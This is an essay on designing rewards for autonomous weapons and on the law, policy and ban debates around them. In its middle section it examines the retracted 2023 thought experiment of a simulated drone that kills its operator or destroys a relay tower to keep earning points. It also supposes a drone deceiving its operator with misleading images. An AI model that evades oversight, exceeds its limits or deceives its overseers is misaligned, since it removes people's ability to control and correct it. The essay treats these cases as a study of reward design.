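An agent that can only fire or hold fire cannot take precautions such as warning people to leave, waiting until a street is empty or using a smaller warhead, whatever its reward. Adding those actions could protect more civilians than increasing the penalty.

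The law also judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known at the time, whereas a reward usually depends on what happened. A reckless shot that happens to hit a fighter earns +1, and a careful shot that kills a hidden civilian earns −C. Averaging over many trials corrects for luck, but a rare kind of situation may occur only once or twice in training. A designer with a simulator can instead score the decision based on what the agent could observe, which the simulator records.

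### When holding fire costs lives

A value of 0 for holding fire makes sense when the target is no immediate threat. Suppose instead that an aircraft is approaching a warship with 200 sailors on board. It is either an attacker that will kill them all or an airliner carrying 290 people. If every life counts equally, shooting saves 200p lives on average and costs 290(1 − p), so the agent fires when p is above

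290 / (290 + 200) = 59%

If the designer counts each sailor twice, the threshold falls to 42%. Counting each passenger twice raises it to 74%.

In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The law requires care for civilians but does not specify how much danger sailors must accept to protect them, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much they should. A designer who writes a reward for an autonomous weapon still has to put a number on it. If the ship has no crew, holding fire risks only equipment, so the agent should need far more confidence before it fires.

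The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they engage equipment, not people. The exemption covers the situations in which waiting for approval is most dangerous. However, it depends on the targets the designers intended, so an exempt agent would still be a danger if it mistook an airliner for a missile.

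### Opponents who adapt and sides that are losing

Unlike the drivers around a self-driving car, an enemy will look for ways to exploit a weapon's caution. If a drone never fires within 100 metres of a hospital, the enemy can park its rocket launchers there. Using patients as a shield is a war crime, but the side using the drone still has duties to those patients. Lowering the penalty until the drone fires would kill some of them. Making the drone fire at random on a small fraction of occasions would mean the launchers were no longer safe there, but it would also kill patients.

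The enemy can also exploit a readiness to fire. If a ship shoots at 42% confidence, the enemy can use cheap decoys to exhaust its missiles, and a decoy near an airliner's route might cause another disaster. The American directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which is much harder than testing against recorded behaviour. A designer can train an opposing agent to look for such tricks, but it will find only those the simulator allows.

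Governments can also be tempted to reduce the penalty. A government that expects to fall if it loses a war has little more to lose, much like an agent with capped losses. Suppose it believes that reducing C from 999 to 9 would raise its chance of survival from 10% to 15%. The weapons would then fire at 90% confidence instead of 99.9%, and civilians would suffer most of the resulting harm. Making the agent more risk-averse does not protect against someone who can edit its reward. Preventing such a change would require a technical lock on the penalty, or officers who refuse to reduce it.

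### The simulated drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

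The society published a summary, and newspapers around the world reported the story as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and the Air Force had never run such a simulation, but that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any actual drone behaves.

The reasoning in the drone scenario is sound for some rewards and simulators. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, earns one point for destroying each, and is forbidden by its operator to attack three of them. Obeying earns 7 points. If killing the operator carries a 50-point penalty, doing so and then attacking all ten sites earns −40. Destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders carries no penalty and also allows all ten attacks, so it earns 10, and an agent that finds this plan will prefer it.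 A penalty for hitting the tower would leave other plans open, such as flying out of radio range. For any of this to happen, the drone must be able to attack things on its own side, and the simulator must include the tower's role in relaying orders.

The self-driving cars that swerved around the line marking a red light are a real example of the same failure. In both cases the penalty covers one way of getting the reward, but the agent still has the same reason to seek it. A better correction is to give points only for attacks the operator has approved. Destroying the tower then earns nothing, since no approvals can arrive, and obeying still earns 7. Even so, the drone could earn 10 by sending the operator misleading pictures that make all ten sites look like proper targets. The trainers would have to judge some of the targets from evidence the drone does not control.

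### The same fault in many weapons

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) asks how much damage an autonomous weapon could do after it starts to fail and before someone stops it. He assumes that the weapon normally works and can lawfully do its job. The potential damage depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings and the delay before a human can act.

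Suppose a software fault makes a weapon choose one wrong target a minute, and it carries 20 missiles. If a person must approve each shot, an alert operator can refuse the first one. If the weapon fires by itself while a person watches, and that person takes five minutes to notice the fault and intervene, it hits five wrong targets. If nobody can intervene, it hits 20. A hundred weapons of this last kind with the same fault could hit 2,000.

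Scharre's main concern is this repetition. A hundred gunners seldom make the same mistake at the same moment, but identical weapons can if a software error, a hacker or an enemy trick affects all of them. He warns that a military could lose many of its own troops this way, or unintentionally escalate a crisis.

As with self-driving cars that share software, the average error rate of autonomous weapons does not show whether their errors are independent or have a shared cause. A 1% rate over 10,000 engagements could mean about 100 independent errors. It could also mean a 5% chance of a shared fault that makes the weapons wrong 20% of the time, causing about 2,000 errors, and a 95% chance of no errors.

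Making each weapon risk-averse does not guard against a fault shared across the fleet. A single-use missile has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong target whether errors are independent or come from a shared fault, so the two cases look the same under any utility curve or CVaR level applied to the missile's own return. Only someone who monitors all the weapons together can see the danger and limit it, for example by grounding the fleet after a few confirmed errors. If the errors are reported within 100 engagements, a shared fault causes about 20 errors instead of 2,000. Running different software in different units would also help, as long as the versions were not all trained in the same flawed simulator.

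Scharre recommends combining people and machines wherever possible, so that a person's flexibility makes up for a machine's inability to step outside its instructions. He argues that testing reduces the risk of failure, but that any complex system will inevitably fail given enough time. His argument for human approval depends on operators having the time and information to refuse. An operator who approves a hundred recommendations an hour may add very little protection.

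### Choosing a tolerable risk

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a way to decide which weapons are too risky. They borrow a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which separates four sources of risk:

- Hazard: what could cause harm, such as a malfunction, a large warhead or long flights without supervision. They include poorly specified reward functions here.
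- Exposure: the people and things within reach, such as civilians, friendly troops and power stations.
- Vulnerability: what makes those people or things easier to harm, such as having no means of leaving the area.
- Response: what reduces the harm, such as limits on area and flight time, remote shutdown and outside audits.

Whether a weapon is acceptable can therefore depend on where it is used. An agent with a C of 99 may pose a small risk in the open ocean, where there are few civilians to hit, but a serious one in a city.

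Regulators would then compare the size of the risk with the community's *risk appetite*, the amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of its aims. They would also consider the quality of the evidence. An observed error rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of 5% if it comes from 100 tests, but not if it comes from 100,000. This part of the proposal usefully corrects the engagement formula, which treats a well-tested 97% and a guess of 97% as equal.

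Deciding whose risk appetite should count is harder. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of all the affected parties to decide, but concede that defining the community is even harder between countries than within one. The people most exposed to a weapon usually live in the country where it is used, and they have no say in its purchase. A designer who chooses C alone makes the forum's decision without consulting any of them.

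### Rules in Washington and Geneva

The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The directive also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set. Its policy statement and list of responsibilities do not mention reward functions or training objectives.

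A reward could still matter under these rules, because a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms differ enough from the version that officials approved. Changing C from 999 to 9 and retraining the agent would greatly alter its behaviour without changing its sensors, targets or recognition code. Whoever applies the directive would have to decide whether that counts as a different algorithm. Writing the required confidence into the approval itself would be safer.

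The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to be public. The think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile. That definition would also cover programs that rank targets for a person to approve, and those programs could also learn from a badly chosen reward.

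Having written principles does not guarantee that an organization follows them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But a weapon's error rate can rise when it is moved to a new place, and nobody would notice without monitoring.

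The Pentagon also plans to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which autonomous systems to buy in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This selection works like a reward. If the score counts targets destroyed but not harm to civilians and friendly troops, the process will favour weapons that fire too readily, even if every designer started with a high penalty.

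International rules are further off. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members agreed to spend two years working out an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

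Reports of the negotiations' outcome cover which weapons states might ban or restrict and whether the rules would be binding, but don't mention training objectives. Negotiators may prefer to leave these out, because a rule about what a weapon does applies to every kind of software, including software that doesn't use rewards.

### Tested limits or prohibition

Supporters of tested limits think some autonomous weapons could be acceptable, or even reduce harm. Scharre cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that robots could cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers and that a ban would be premature. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save its own life, so its designer can set a high C without asking a soldier to accept the danger. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could already use such weapons lawfully in a few settings, such as against military vehicles under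 the sea, where no civilians are present.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Its concern about unpredictability applies strongly to learned policies, because a designer who knows the reward may still not know what the agent will do in a new situation. Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so any ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold. They would tolerate a very unpredictable weapon if it could do only negligible harm.

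Both camps would restrict weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. They disagree most about accurate weapons that target people. If trials showed that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as human crews in the same situations, Arkin's argument would favour using it. Many supporters of prohibition would still oppose it for any choice of C, because they think a machine should not decide to kill a person, however rarely it errs.

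Supporters of prohibition also doubt that such trials could be convincing, because the enemy, the terrain and the number of civilians vary so much between wars. Opponents of prohibition doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. Inspectors can measure a drone's range and warhead, but a software update can remove the step at which a person approves each strike. Tested limits have the same weakness, because an update can also change the penalty or the required confidence after testing.
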